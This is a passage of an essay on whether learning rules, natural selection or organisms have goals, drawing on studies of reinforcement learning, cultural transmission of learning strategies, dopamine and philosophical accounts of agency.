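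$$\alpha\, p_i\,(u_i - \bar u)$$

where $u_i$ is the reward for action $i$ and $\bar u$ is the average reward at the current probabilities.

A single bird's probabilities jump up and down with each visit, but the smaller the learning rate, the more closely they follow the smooth curve of the replicator equation. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) credits this result to a 1997 paper by Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) describes several other learning rules that lead to the same equation. Fernando and colleagues also report that Yonatan Loewenstein derived it in 2011 for synapses that change according to how neural activity and reward vary together.

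But the equation only tracks proportions. The bird has one set of probabilities, and nothing in the bird reproduces when one of them rises. The equation also cannot introduce new actions, because an action with zero probability stays at zero. Evolution gets new variants from mutation, while a learner needs some other source of new behaviour.

### Is learning goalless too?

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner thought that reinforcement could replace purpose in explaining behaviour, just as natural selection had replaced a designer in explaining the eye. Wasserman (2025), in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, defends this view with examples of human creativity. In one, Dean Simonton studied Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* and concluded that Picasso had accumulated variants of each main figure, selected among them only later, and "could not see where he was going until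 after he got there".

Even if this is right, Picasso chose among his sketches by some standard of what the painting needed. A painter can judge a work against a goal without knowing how it will turn out. Natural selection involves no such judgement, because variants become common just by leaving more copies. In a brain with value systems, whether a synapse grows stronger can depend on how another part of the brain responds to the result. Selection in brains therefore has an internal standard that evolution lacks, so even if evolution has no goals, it doesn't follow that learning has none.

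An internal standard is not enough to make a goal, however. Darwin III followed objects because stimulation of its retina strengthened certain synapses, and it did not need to represent seeing as an outcome to bring about. A rat that presses a lever less once it no longer wants the food does represent an outcome. Cross learning could not produce that change before the next press, because it adjusts probabilities only after an action and its reward. Selection may have helped to build the circuits that let the rat do this, which would explain how it came to represent outcomes without casting doubt on whether it does.

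The standard still comes largely from evolution. Hamidi and Deacon trace rewards back to the levels at which a body must keep things such as its temperature, which they trace in turn to natural selection. But Garson argues that selection within a brain can also create new functions. On his theory, a circuit's function is whatever effect led the brain to keep it over others. He suggests that addiction may strengthen circuits that are functional in this sense but dysfunctional by the standard of natural selection.

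A bee's sting has the function of protecting the colony but doesn't represent anything, so a function is not the same as a goal. Functions that arise within a lifetime still matter to the test of whether a goal comes from an animal's own history. One area of the human brain responds to written words that follow the spelling rules of the reader's language. Writing is too recent for natural selection to have shaped an area for it. If selection among synapses produced that area, then the reader's own experience gave it the function of reading.

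## Do people learn from their culture how to learn?

A child who learns to read develops a brain area for written words, almost always with help from adults who teach the letters and correct mistakes. These adults pass on a way of learning as well as some facts, because a child who can read can learn from people who are far away or dead. Heyes (2019), in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, compares facts to grist and the mental processes that work on them to mills. If a neighbour tells someone that a certain mushroom is poisonous, that fact is new grist. The mill changes when the person learns from others whose advice about mushrooms to trust.

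### Whom to copy

A social learning strategy is a rule about when to learn from others, or from whom. Researchers have described at least 26, including "copy the majority" and "copy the successful". Models of cultural evolution usually treat these strategies as fixed regardless of experience. In *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025) tested whether people instead learn them from reward.

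In the first of six experiments, 285 people chose 50 times between two colours, one of which paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%. They could also see computer-generated choices presented as those of earlier players. The majority favoured the better colour for one group and the worse colour for the other. Everyone then chose between two new colours that were equally good. On the first of these choices, 92% of the first group followed the majority, compared with 30% of the second. In another experiment, the effect carried over to guessing the number of items on a screen, where people who had found the majority reliable moved their guesses further towards another person's.

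Schultner and colleagues explain this with an ordinary reward-learning rule. The value of an option is a weighted sum of its features, some of which happen to be social:

$$Q = s_{\text{colour}}\,w_{\text{colour}} + s_{\text{others}}\,w_{\text{others}}$$

Here $s_{\text{others}}$ is the share of other players who chose the option, $s_{\text{colour}}$ is 1 if the option has that colour, and each weight $w$ reflects how well a feature has predicted reward. After every choice, each weight changes by the learning rate times the prediction error times the feature. Suppose the weights start at 0, the learning rate is 0.2, and a player wins 1 by picking a colour that 80% of the others chose. The weight for that colour rises to 0.2, and the weight for others' choices rises to 0.16. When two new colours appear, their colour weights are both 0, but the one that 80% of the others chose has a value of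 0.128 and the other has a value of 0.032, so the player begins to copy the majority without any special mechanism for copying.

If one mechanism handles both kinds of feature, they should compete, much as the two signals did in Kamin's blocking experiment. People did learn less about a good colour when the majority's choice also predicted the reward than when they saw the colour alone.

These results show that experience can quickly reverse a strategy, but not that people start without one. The best-fitting version of the model allowed for an initial leaning, which could come from genes or earlier life. The experiment also gave immediate and consistent feedback, which is rare in everyday life. Barfuss, Tittel and Mann (2026) point out that this line of research has left questions about timescales open.

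### Differences between societies

Mesoudi, Chang and colleagues (2015), in *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West*, asked students to design a virtual arrowhead over three seasons of 30 hunts. Before almost every hunt, a player could either adjust the design or copy one of five earlier players, whose scores they could see. According to the study's statistical model, British men copied on about 14% of hunts in the first season, and men from a fairly traditional part of mainland China on about 26%. Copying improved scores in both groups, so the British students would have scored higher by copying more often.

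Students in Hong Kong, and Chinese students who had moved to Britain a year or two earlier, copied about as often as the British, so shared ancestry doesn't explain the pattern well. Mesoudi and colleagues suggest that Western influence had changed how these two groups learned. But the immigrants came almost entirely from China's three largest cities and may have copied just as rarely before they left. In the third season, when the best design changed without warning, the other groups copied almost as much as the mainland students, so the differences were not fixed.

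How parents want children to learn may vary less between cultures. *Parental perspectives on children's social learning in four cultures* reports the opinions of 303 parents in Congo, Scotland and the United States, rather than observations of children learning. The parents broadly agreed that children should learn from adults by imitation and teaching, and from other children by collaboration, but disagreed about what children should learn.

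### Cognitive gadgets

In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), Heyes argues that humans inherit several of their mental mechanisms through culture, including those for literacy, imitation and mindreading (attributing thoughts and feelings to others). Genes provide what Heyes calls a starter kit: a friendlier temperament than other apes have, an early interest in faces and voices, and larger general capacities for learning and self-control. Children then build the specialised mechanisms through contact with people who already have them.

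Heyes counts only some social learning strategies as learned from culture. An animal that happens to watch one neighbour more closely will learn more from that neighbour, without following any rule about whom to trust. Older children and adults can also use rules they can put into words, such as "copy the boat builder with the biggest fleet". In a 2014 study that Heyes describes, people followed an adviser to the extent that they believed the adviser wanted to help. The effect disappeared when the researchers told participants that the advisers did not know which option they were recommending. Heyes argues that people learn such rules from one another, and one of her reasons is that the rules differ between societies.

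Literacy is the least controversial cognitive gadget. Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (*The emergence of the visual word form*, 2018) scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times each, before and during their first year at school, to track how their brains responded to words as they learned to read.

The argument about imitation is more surprising, because many psychologists have thought that babies can imitate from birth. Copying a facial expression is difficult because a baby can see the other person's face but not its own. Heyes proposes that experience links the sight of a movement to the feeling of making it. Babies get this experience by watching their own hands, looking in mirrors and, above all, having adults imitate them.

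Experiments show that training of this kind can change imitation. Adults do not usually imitate robots, but after a short period of making the same movements as a robot, they imitated it as much as they imitated people. As this theory predicts, learning by imitation also fails to transfer between body parts. People who had watched a sequence of key presses could reproduce it with the same fingers, but not with their thumbs or with their hands crossed. A large study in 2016 tested newborns on 11 gestures and found that they imitated none of them, and *Faces and Voices Processing in Human and Primate Brains* describes later reanalyses that cast further doubt on older findings of imitation in newborns.

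*Origin of cultural learning* (2023), a news release from LMU Munich, describes a study in which babies whose mothers imitated them more at six months were better imitators at 18 months. In *The role of sensorimotor experience in the development of mimicry in infancy*, de Klerk, Lamy‐Yang and Southgate (2018) looked for a similar connection in four-month-olds' facial expressions. Both studies fit the theory, but neither changed how mothers behaved. Mothers who imitate a lot may also pass on genes that make their children good imitators.

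Heyes's case about mindreading relies partly on the history of Nicaraguan Sign Language. Deaf people who learned the language early in its development, when it had few words for mental states, did worse at recognising that someone else held a false belief than people who learned it later. The first group was about ten years older and so had had longer to work out other people's minds for themselves, but they had lacked conversation about them.

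### Genes, culture or both?

In a commentary published with Heyes's summary, the psychologist Marco Del Giudice objects to how the book uses twin studies. These studies compare identical twins with fraternal ones to estimate heritability, the share of the differences between people that genetic differences account for. One study put the heritability of imitation at 30%, but the book cites it as showing that identical twins are no more alike in imitation than fraternal twins. Another study put it at 45%. Estimates for mindreading are mostly between 15% and 35%.

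Del Giudice is right about the heritability figures, but, as he explains, they can't settle the argument. Interest and skill in chess are 40–50% heritable, yet nobody thinks we evolved to play chess. Conversely, an ability that develops from genes in the same way in everyone would have a heritability near zero. The training experiments are better evidence, although they show only that experience can change imitation, not that imitation originally develops through experience.

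Other critics doubt that mindreading resembles literacy. According to *Why reading minds is not like reading words*, learning to read reuses brain areas that evolved for recognising objects and faces, but there is no evidence that the areas for mindreading evolved for something else. Heyes suggests that gadgets such as imitation spread because groups with better imitators hunted and fought more successfully, and so grew or split into new groups. In *Did social cognition evolve by cultural group selection?*, Morin points out that literacy didn't spread that way, and asks why older gadgets would have.

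Gene–culture coevolution is an intermediate position. Once people lived by shared norms, those whose genes helped them pick up norms quickly would have had an advantage, so culture would have selected for innate learning abilities. As in the Baldwin effect, the behaviour would have come first, in this case through culture, and genetic change would have followed. Heyes replies in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that selection could also have acted directly on the ways of thinking that people learned from one another. Heyes also looked for signs that gadgets had become innate, such as faster learning under natural conditions than unnatural ones, and found none. This may be because gadgets have to track things that change faster than genes can, such as who in a group currently knows most.

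The evidence for cultural inheritance is very strong for literacy, good for explicit rules about whom to trust, and still disputed for imitation and mindreading. Even imitation and mindreading probably involve a lot of learning from others, because the critics mainly object to how small a role Heyes gives genes.

### Baldwin's social heredity

Baldwin had anticipated part of this debate. Le's *Organic Selection and Social Heredity* shows that he regarded copying, imitation and teaching as a second form of inheritance alongside physical inheritance. He counted it as heredity because it passes abilities from one generation to the next and affects which physical variations survive. Some of these abilities, he wrote, "never do become, congenital at all".

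Later biologists mostly left this out. George Gaylord Simpson, who named the Baldwin effect in 1953, described it as a learned behaviour eventually becoming innate. But if the young can reliably learn a behaviour from their elders, there is less selection pressure for it to become innate. Baldwin thought that in humans selection had broken up instincts to make room for social learning. Le therefore argues that the effect can increase plasticity instead of replacing it.

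Learning rules can improve through social heredity, as well as through genetic change and individual experience. Social heredity comes closer to meeting Maynard Smith's conditions for natural selection than the strengthening of synapses does, because it involves something like copying. One teacher can pass a method to 30 pupils, whose versions resemble the teacher's, and more people may adopt a method that works. The resemblance is less exact than with DNA because it depends on repeated lessons and conversations, but Heyes notes that selection doesn't require exact copies.

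### Learning to test oneself

A student can learn to study by closing the book and trying to recall what it said. In 2006 the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke compared this method with rereading. One group of students read a passage in four study periods. Another read it in the first period and spent the other three recalling it. Five minutes later, the students who had reread it remembered 83% of the passage and those who had tested themselves remembered 71%. A week later, the rereaders remembered 40% and the self-testers 61%.

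A student who judged study methods by their immediate results would abandon recall, the better method. Genes may have given people a memory that benefits from recall, but they evidently don't make everyone study this way. Culture can preserve the method because a teacher can recommend it to students who have not yet seen it work, and insist on it while it still seems worse.

Heyes points out that good variants of a learning strategy can spread even if neither teachers nor learners understand what makes them good. Bad ones can spread too. In *Reward is enough for social learning* (2025), Schultner and colleagues give the example of people who keep listening to their elders because it wins them approval, even when the elders' advice is not the best available. A strategy can therefore spread through a culture without benefiting the person who uses it, just as a reward can drive learning without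 increasing fitness.

### Who is the author of the rule?

The student's new learning rule has no single author. Evolution shaped the memory it relies on, someone first thought of studying this way, researchers measured the benefit, and a teacher passed it on. Hardly anyone invents every part of anything they do, so requiring that would be too strict a test of authorship.

Asking what keeps the rule in use is more informative. Suppose one student practises recall out of habit, because a teacher used to reward it, and another because they know it helps in the long run. Both are preparing for an exam next week. If the school then announces that the exam will start in five minutes, the second student has a reason to reread the notes instead, but the first will probably keep practising recall.

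This is a devaluation test for a learning strategy. Researchers could run it by changing an exam date and recording whether students changed their method before seeing any results. The experiment with advisers was close to such a test. Participants stopped relying on the advisers' motives once they knew that the advisers lacked the relevant information, so an explanation alone was enough to change whom they trusted.

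Adopting or rejecting a learning strategy for reasons is a stronger sign of agency than having one that genes or dopamine produced. Grossman's mice adjusted how fast they learned, but nothing suggested that they judged whether the adjustment had helped. A student who compares two methods judges how well each one helps them learn, and can switch for that reason. Other people may have taught the student how to weigh such reasons, but the student still does the weighing, just as someone who learned arithmetic at school does their own sums.

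People may choose how they learn less often than they think, since they can also invent reasons for a habit afterwards. And choosing a method well doesn't make the goal a student's own. A student may want to pass an exam only because their family and school have always rewarded good marks.

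## Can natural selection or an evolved learning rule have goals?

Suppose a student wants good marks only because family and school have rewarded good marks with approval. Approval is presumably rewarding because people who cared what others thought of them tended to leave more descendants. The student's wish can therefore be traced to an evolved reward function, and from there to natural selection. Perhaps the wish is only a means to a much older end, and the goal really belongs to the learning rule or to the process that shaped it.

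### The case for the rule

Natural selection produces things that look designed for a purpose. IAI News' *Looking at genes through a human lens* gives the example of orchids whose flowers mimic female bees, attracting males that pollinate them. Unlike the flower, a learning rule can reach the same result in many ways. A rat will learn to press a lever, pull a chain or run through a maze, depending on which brings food, and it will learn again if the food moves. Because the rat's habits change while the rule and the outcome stay the same, the rule itself can seem to be what pursues the food.

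Two older theories of goal-directedness, both described in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022), support this view. For the philosopher Ernest Nagel, a system is goal-directed if it can reach the same end state by different paths and from different starting points, and corrects for disturbances on the way. His example is the body's regulation of the water content of blood. A dopamine rule that guides a rat to food seems to qualify too. For the biologist Ernst Mayr, a process is goal-directed if an evolved program guides it towards an end point. Mayr allowed for "open" programs that learning can modify, and an inherited learning rule with a built-in reward function is close to what he had in mind.

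Okasha finds problems with both theories. Nagel had to add an obscure extra condition to exclude a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Behaviour alone rarely shows which of several outcomes is the goal. A salmon can also head for the stream where it hatched even if the stream has dried up. Mayr's theory treats the genome as a set of instructions, although what genes do depends heavily on their surroundings. Okasha thinks it more promising to look for an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the goal and helps bring it about. His suggestion amounts to the test of representing a goal.

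### Natural selection as an agent

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha distinguishes between treating the products of natural selection as agents and treating selection itself as one. Robert Wilson's review of the book illustrates the first with a cactus. A biologist might say that the cactus "wants" to survive and that its spines are its strategy for keeping herbivores away. Saying that Mother Nature gave the cactus its spines would treat selection as the agent.

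Okasha thinks that the first way of speaking is often useful and that biologists should drop the second. Everyone knows that selection has no beliefs or desires, but Okasha objects that the metaphor encourages the mistaken idea that evolution is directed towards ever higher fitness, as Veit (2021) explains in *Agential thinking*. Selection has no foresight. In Sean Carroll's interview *Samir Okasha on the Philosophy of Agency and Evolution*, Okasha gives the example of saying that trees grow tall to get more sunlight. Spelled out, this means that trees slightly taller than their neighbours had an advantage, generation after generation.

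Trees also show why selection need not raise average fitness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every tree in a forest of short trees has a fitness of 10. A single tall tree would gain 4 from extra light and lose 3 by growing its trunk, for a fitness of 11. Once all the trees are tall, none gets extra light but each still loses 3 by growing its trunk, so they all have a fitness of 7. A short tree among them would be shaded and have a fitness of 5. Tall trees are fitter than short ones at every stage, so they take over, and average fitness falls from 10 to 7.

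Selection can even move a population in a cycle, and an agent that behaved this way would have no settled goal. Male side-blotched lizards have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males take territory from blue ones, yellow males sneak past orange ones to mate, and blue males guard their mates against yellow ones. When one type is common, the type that beats it has an advantage, so the population cycles through all three.

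Okasha argues that we can treat even an organism as an agent only if its traits evolved to serve one overall end, its own fitness. He calls this condition unity of purpose. Most organisms come close to meeting it, but there are exceptions. In Okasha's example, an ant infected with a liver fluke still forages for its own benefit, but every evening the parasite makes it climb to the top of a blade of grass and clamp itself there. The climbing serves the fluke because it makes a sheep more likely to eat the ant, which the fluke needs to complete its life cycle.

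Wilson points out that no organism is perfectly unified, so unity must be a matter of degree. Okasha states the unity condition for evolved organisms, but natural selection would meet it far less well than any ant. Selection produced both the fluke's ability to control ants and the ant's habits of self-preservation, so if it were an agent, it would be working against itself in every parasite and host.

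### What do selfish genes commit anyone to?

Genes are a more definite candidate for having goals than selection as a whole. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins described genes as having goals and strategies, with organisms as their vehicles, but he insisted that this was a metaphor. According to Veit, Dawkins later regretted the title because some readers concluded that genes have desires or that people are naturally selfish.

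Other defenders of agent language also claim less than it suggests. In *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, a review of Okasha's book, Andy Gardner (2019) defends talk of agents. Veit reports that Gardner accepts that biologists could in principle describe only how gene frequencies change, but thinks they would make slower progress. On this view, a biologist who talks about a gene's strategy is predicting which genes will spread, without claiming that genes want anything.

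The philosopher Daniel Dennett goes further and denies that there is a sharp line between really having beliefs and goals and merely behaving as if one had them. In his view, a thermostat and an adult human differ only in complexity, and what matters is whether treating something as an agent helps us understand and predict it. If he is right, calling a gene's goals metaphorical is not enough to dismiss them. But those goals would be extremely simple, and the difference in complexity between a gene and a rat would still matter.

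Red fire ants show how hard it is to decide when to treat genes as agents. Workers with one variant of the gene Gp-9 kill queens that lack it, and probably recognise them by smell. We could say that the variant is eliminating its rival. Wilson asks why we shouldn't simply say that the ants are killing the queens, since the ants do the smelling and attacking. The same applies to genes that help to build a dopamine system. Such a gene may spread because its carriers are good at finding food, but the animal does the searching, remembering and choosing.

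Describing organisms as agents can also lead biologists to overlook possibilities. Veit describes bacteria that make a glue, which lets them form a mat at the surface of a liquid, where there is more oxygen. Biologists call mutants that live in the mat without making glue "cheats", and when cheats multiply, the mat falls apart. But cheats can also leave a doomed mat and start a new one, and in a 2014 experiment, groups that reproduced through cheats became fitter than groups that purged them. Veit thinks the word "cheat" had made this idea harder to see, since it suggests that a group would do best to get rid of them. That is plausible, but he acknowledges that the mistake may have been the word "cheat", not the decision to treat the cells as agents.

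### Trying out and steering

Another approach is to ask what kind of process each candidate is. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski, a researcher in the theory of agents, distinguishes two kinds of process that people often call optimisation. A selection process tries many candidates, gets feedback on each and keeps the best. A control process steers a single course of events. A heat-seeking missile, for example, cannot repeat its flight to compare results, and each turn it makes affects which turns it can make next.

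A chess program is a controller, because every move in a real game counts, but it chooses each move by comparing many possible ones. An animal that plans works in a similar way. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* has names for the difference between this kind of search and evolution's. Evolution searches in the territory, because its candidates are real organisms that live or die, while a planner searches in a map, which is its own model of the world. A search in the territory can succeed without representing anything, as long as the test works, but a search in a map can succeed only if the map is good enough.

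The dopamine rule is harder to classify as selection or control. It strengthens whichever actions brought reward, which looks like selection among actions. However, Demski counts a repeated choice between levers as control, because the learner experiences the consequences of every choice. For example, a bird that looks for food in a bad field goes hungry, even though it learns from the attempt.

| Process | What it tries out | Where the test happens | Cost of a bad option |
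|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Inherited variants | In the world, over generations | Its carriers leave fewer offspring |
| Dopamine rule | Actions | In the world, within one life | The animal loses food, time or safety |
| Planning animal | Possible actions | In the animal's model of the world | A little time, if the model is accurate |

These categories can overlap. *I used to define "agent" as "both a searcher and a controller"* suggests that evolution can also seem to steer the world towards states in which organisms are fit, so that it "searches using a process of iterative control", while humans control by searching. Demski does not think that a controller needs an inner search to be agent-like. Plants have no inner search, as far as anyone can tell, but they achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings. The dopamine rule's lack of foresight therefore counts against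 its being agent-like but does not rule it out.

### Testing the dopamine rule

The standard version of the rule, in which dopamine signals a reward prediction error, tracks expected reward but does not represent fitness. Someone might argue that the expectation of reward is the rule's goal, as the set temperature is a thermostat's goal.

However, a thermostat reduces its error by heating the room until the temperature matches the setting, whereas the dopamine rule reduces its error by changing the expectation until it matches the reward. The expectation is therefore an estimate rather than a target. A bird that has learned to expect nothing from an empty field has a prediction error of zero there, even though it is still hungry. Behaviour moves towards food because positive errors strengthen the actions that came before them, and this can happen without anything in the rule representing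 food.

The rule does better at finding new ways to reach an outcome. If a lever stops giving food, negative errors weaken the habit of pressing it, and the rat tries other things. But the rule applies the same formula to every failure, so the rat's way of getting food changes while the rule itself stays the same.

Finding new routes is also weak evidence of a goal when a simple mechanism can explain it. Okasha gives the example of *Portia* spiders, which make long detours around obstacles to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it. Experiments showed that the spiders choose each direction by a rule of thumb based on whether they can see horizontal lines, although they look as if they are planning.

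Whether the learning rule is a single unit depends on how we describe it. Written as mathematics, it is one short equation. In the brain, dopamine also seems to signal errors about neutral cues and the animal's own movements, and not all of these signals lead the animal towards reward. The dopamine system looks more like several related teaching signals than a single agent pursuing reward.

A rat's reward function came from selection among its ancestors, not from anything in the rat's own life. A defender of the view that the learning rule has goals could argue that the rule, unlike the rat, was present throughout that history and exists today because it led earlier animals to food and mates. This is the best argument that the rule has goals, but sweeteners and drugs challenge it because they separate reward from the benefits that explain why the rule evolved.

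### Sweeteners and drugs

For most of evolutionary history, sweet food usually contained energy. In 1950 the psychologists Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby reported that hungry rats would learn to get water sweetened with saccharin, which supplies little or no energy and did nothing for their hunger. If the learning rule's goal was energy, it failed repeatedly without leading the rats to try another way of getting it. The rats' behaviour in this experiment fits the goal of sweetness better, since the rule succeeded at that, even though selection favoured a liking for sweetness because of the energy.

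Evolution has tied reward to energy as well as taste, so a sweetener without calories is a weaker substitute for sugar. In 2008 Ivan de Araujo and colleagues studied mice with a genetic change that left them unable to taste sweetness. The mice still came to prefer sugar water to plain water, and sugar raised dopamine in their striatum. They did not develop a preference for the calorie-free sweetener sucralose. Energy is still only a proxy for fitness, and mules like apples even though almost all of them are sterile.

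Drugs interfere more directly. Cocaine blocks the removal of dopamine after neurons release it, so the signal no longer depends only on what the animal has obtained. In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish modelled this as a boost to the signal that expectation cannot cancel. As a monkey learns that a tone predicts juice, the error when the juice arrives shrinks to zero. But if a drug keeps the error at 2 or more and the learning rate is 0.5, the value of a cue that predicts the drug rises by at least 1 every time, without limit.

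Redish's model predicts that blocking should fail with such drugs, because even a fully expected dose would produce an error. In 2007 Leigh Panlilio and colleagues found that blocking did occur with cocaine in rats, so the model is too simple. Even so, the synapses that dopamine changes respond to the dopamine itself, whether it comes from food or from a drug. An agent that used dopamine as a guide to survival would have reason to discount the signal after taking cocaine, but the rule has no means of discounting it.

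### A function without a goal

Defenders of the rule are right that its history explains what it is for, but that gives it a function rather than a goal. On a common account, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it. Okasha notes that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. A trait keeps its function even when it fails to perform it. A damaged heart still has the function of pumping blood, and a dopamine system under cocaine still has the function of guiding the animal towards things that help it survive and reproduce.

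When a behaviour has both a function and a goal, the two can differ. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright discussed freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day. Experiments with artificial light can show that the plankton are keeping the brightness around them roughly constant, so Wright took this to be the goal of their movement. He thought its function was to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks the function is more likely to be avoiding predators, but agrees that it can differ from the goal. Rats that work for saccharin are a similar case. If their behaviour has a goal, it is the sweet drink, while the function of their taste for sweetness is to get them energy.

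Okasha adds that we can usually restate the goal of a behaviour as a goal of the whole organism. If the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach a warmer place, then that is also the swallow's goal. It is harder to restate a function as a goal of the organism. For example, dopamine may have the function of adjusting a rat's synapses, but the rat does not have the goal of adjusting them.

Someone who agrees with Dennett could object that this only describes how we talk, but the difference also affects what a system can do with information. A system that wanted energy, and could learn that saccharin contains none, would have a reason to look elsewhere. The dopamine rule can respond to that discovery only if it changes the reward or the prediction error. The rule's evolutionary history explains why rats like sweet things, but it doesn't follow that the rule, rather than the rat, is pursuing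 sugar.

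## What would make the goals the organism's own, and could the answer be neither?

If the dopamine rule isn't pursuing sugar, the obvious alternative is that the rat is. A critic could object that natural selection built the rat too, so its wants are also just evolved functions. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several conditions for an organism to have goals of its own, and they disagree about how much learning this takes.

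Three imaginary animals help to compare the proposals. All three live on pellets, and red pellets are good while yellow ones are bitter. The reflex animal was born with a fixed connection between seeing red and biting. The dopamine-trained animal began by biting everything, and reward prediction errors gradually strengthened its response to red. The prefrontal learner has lived through many changes in which colour is good, and it now uses its prefrontal activity to work out the current one. If the colours swap, the reflex animal keeps biting red, the dopamine-trained animal changes over many bites, and the prefrontal learner switches within a bite or two.

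### Learning as the source of reasons

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought the important difference was between the first two animals. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains Dretske's argument with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system already enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, but at first this state has no special effect on pecking. Because eating the pellets is rewarding, a connection forms between the state and pecking. It forms partly because the state occurs when red pellets are there, since pecking during a state that occurred at random would have been rewarded less reliably. What the state indicates therefore helps to explain why the bird now pecks, which for Dretske means that a thought governs the bird's behaviour.

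The reflex animal fails this condition because nothing in its own life explains its reflex. A real example is the newly hatched cuckoo, which rolls the other eggs out of the nest. This removes its competitors for food, but the cuckoo surely doesn't know that this is the purpose. The dopamine-trained animal and the prefrontal learner both pass, but the prefrontal learner would have passed even before its prefrontal cortex learned a new algorithm, so the algorithm adds only flexibility.

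In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) objects that if trial and error within a life can give an inner state its meaning, trial and error among ancestors should be able to do the same for an innate state. Dretske accepted that his view left no room for innate beliefs. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that Dretske also needed a moment when learning stops and the meaning becomes fixed, because only then could the animal make a mistake. Fodor questioned whether anything marks that moment. This is an especially difficult problem for Dretske's view when an animal, like the prefrontal learner, never stops learning.

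Even so, Dretske's distinction matters to whether a goal is the organism's own. Events in the dopamine-trained animal's own life explain its taste for red pellets, whereas events in the lives of other animals explain the reflex. The fourth test of agency draws the same distinction, since it is whether a goal arose from the candidate's own history.

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a program that labels images, learned to output "panda" in response to internal patterns that occur when it receives pictures of pandas. It meets Dretske's conditions but doesn't seem to pursue anything. Butlin therefore adds that an agent must learn to do things because of what they make possible later. Suppose the pellets are under a lid. Lifting the lid brings no reward itself, but the value of the pellets spreads back to lifting it, so the dopamine-trained animal learns to do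 it. AlexNet could not learn anything similar, because its label for one image has no effect on which image comes next.

By this standard the dopamine-trained animal is a minimal agent, and it would remain one if its synapses stopped changing, because Butlin's test concerns how the behaviour arose. Butlin also says that systems that only choose between levers are generally not agents, since their choices do not change the situation they face next. This seems to exclude the simplest networks that Wang and colleagues trained. But one of their networks gave up reward on its first pull to find out which lever gave the most reward, then used that information on later pulls, which looks like doing something for what it makes possible later.

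The prefrontal algorithm adds more if it involves planning. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems that search ahead with a model of their environment can do something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons". *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) is stricter and treats the ability to model the consequences of one's actions as the essential property of any agent. On that account, the dopamine-trained animal is not an agent, and the prefrontal learner is one only if it has acquired such models. The network that planned its way through a maze suggests this is possible. But in Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' alternative model, the cortex only tracks the state of the world, and the basal ganglia choose by learned values. If that is how brains work, the prefrontal learner is better informed than the dopamine-trained animal but not a different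 kind of agent.

### Agency without learning

Other accounts begin with what it takes to be a living thing. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) propose three conditions for agency. Individuality means the system marks itself off from its surroundings, as a cell does by building its own membrane. Gas in a container does not, because the container sets its limits. Interactional asymmetry means the system regulates its exchanges with the environment. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who slips fall in much the same way, but only the diver caused the fall. Normativity means the activity can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself. A tremor in Parkinson's disease comes from the person's own body, but it cannot succeed or fail by such a standard.

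A system has to meet all three conditions at once. When a cat warms her kitten, the warmth is good for the kitten by the kitten's own standard, but the mother regulates the kitten's temperature. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all the conditions. It has to keep its chemistry going or die, so food is good for it whether or not anyone is watching.

If a bacterium can be an agent, an animal doesn't need to learn to be one. But Barandiaran and colleagues define agency for one exchange with the environment at a time. They also argue that a mechanism acts like an outside constraint on the organism if it follows a fixed norm whatever state the organism is in. A biting reflex that worked the same way in a full animal as in a starving one would therefore not be the animal's own action, whereas a reflex that depended on hunger might be. The two learners should be judged the same way, by whether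 the needs of the whole body affect what they do. The prefrontal algorithm again adds only flexibility, unless some pattern of brain activity comes to sustain itself as a living cell does, which the definition allows. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) applies the same general idea to everything from protocells to people.

Behaviour that does not maintain the organism is a problem for this account. Pacific salmon swim upstream, spawn and die. Their journey looks like action if anything does, but it hardly maintains the salmon.

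The philosopher Denis Walsh, in *Organisms, Agency, and Evolution* (2015), treats agency as something we can observe in what a whole organism does. An organism is an agent if it can respond to its circumstances in ways that tend to achieve its goals, even if it doesn't represent those goals. All three animals can do this to some extent, and for Walsh greater flexibility means greater agency. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne criticize the claim that agency exists in all organisms and that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain it, calling it "theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology". Their objection is strong, because researchers can already explain much of animal learning in these ways, but a rat may still be looking for food even when we can explain how it finds it.

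Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, also think agency comes in degrees. In their theory, something larger and external directs a goal-directed thing, as a food gradient directs a bacterium. An agent contains such directing structures, and it is more of an agent the more levels of them it has and the deeper they go. The prefrontal learner contains a slow learning process that shapes a fast one, so it is probably more of an agent than the dopamine-trained animal, even if both want the same pellets.

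The psychologist Michael Tomasello sets a higher minimum in *The Evolution of Agency* (2022). In his account, an agent compares its goal with what it perceives and acts to close the gap, so a worm that only reacts to stimuli is not an agent, but a lizard is. Mammals such as squirrels can also imagine several plans and compare them before acting. Great apes and humans have further levels of control. By this standard, the reflex animal is not an agent. The dopamine-trained animal is a borderline case, because it can act on stored values without representing a goal to compare with the world. If the prefrontal learner plans, it resembles the squirrel.

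### Unity of purpose

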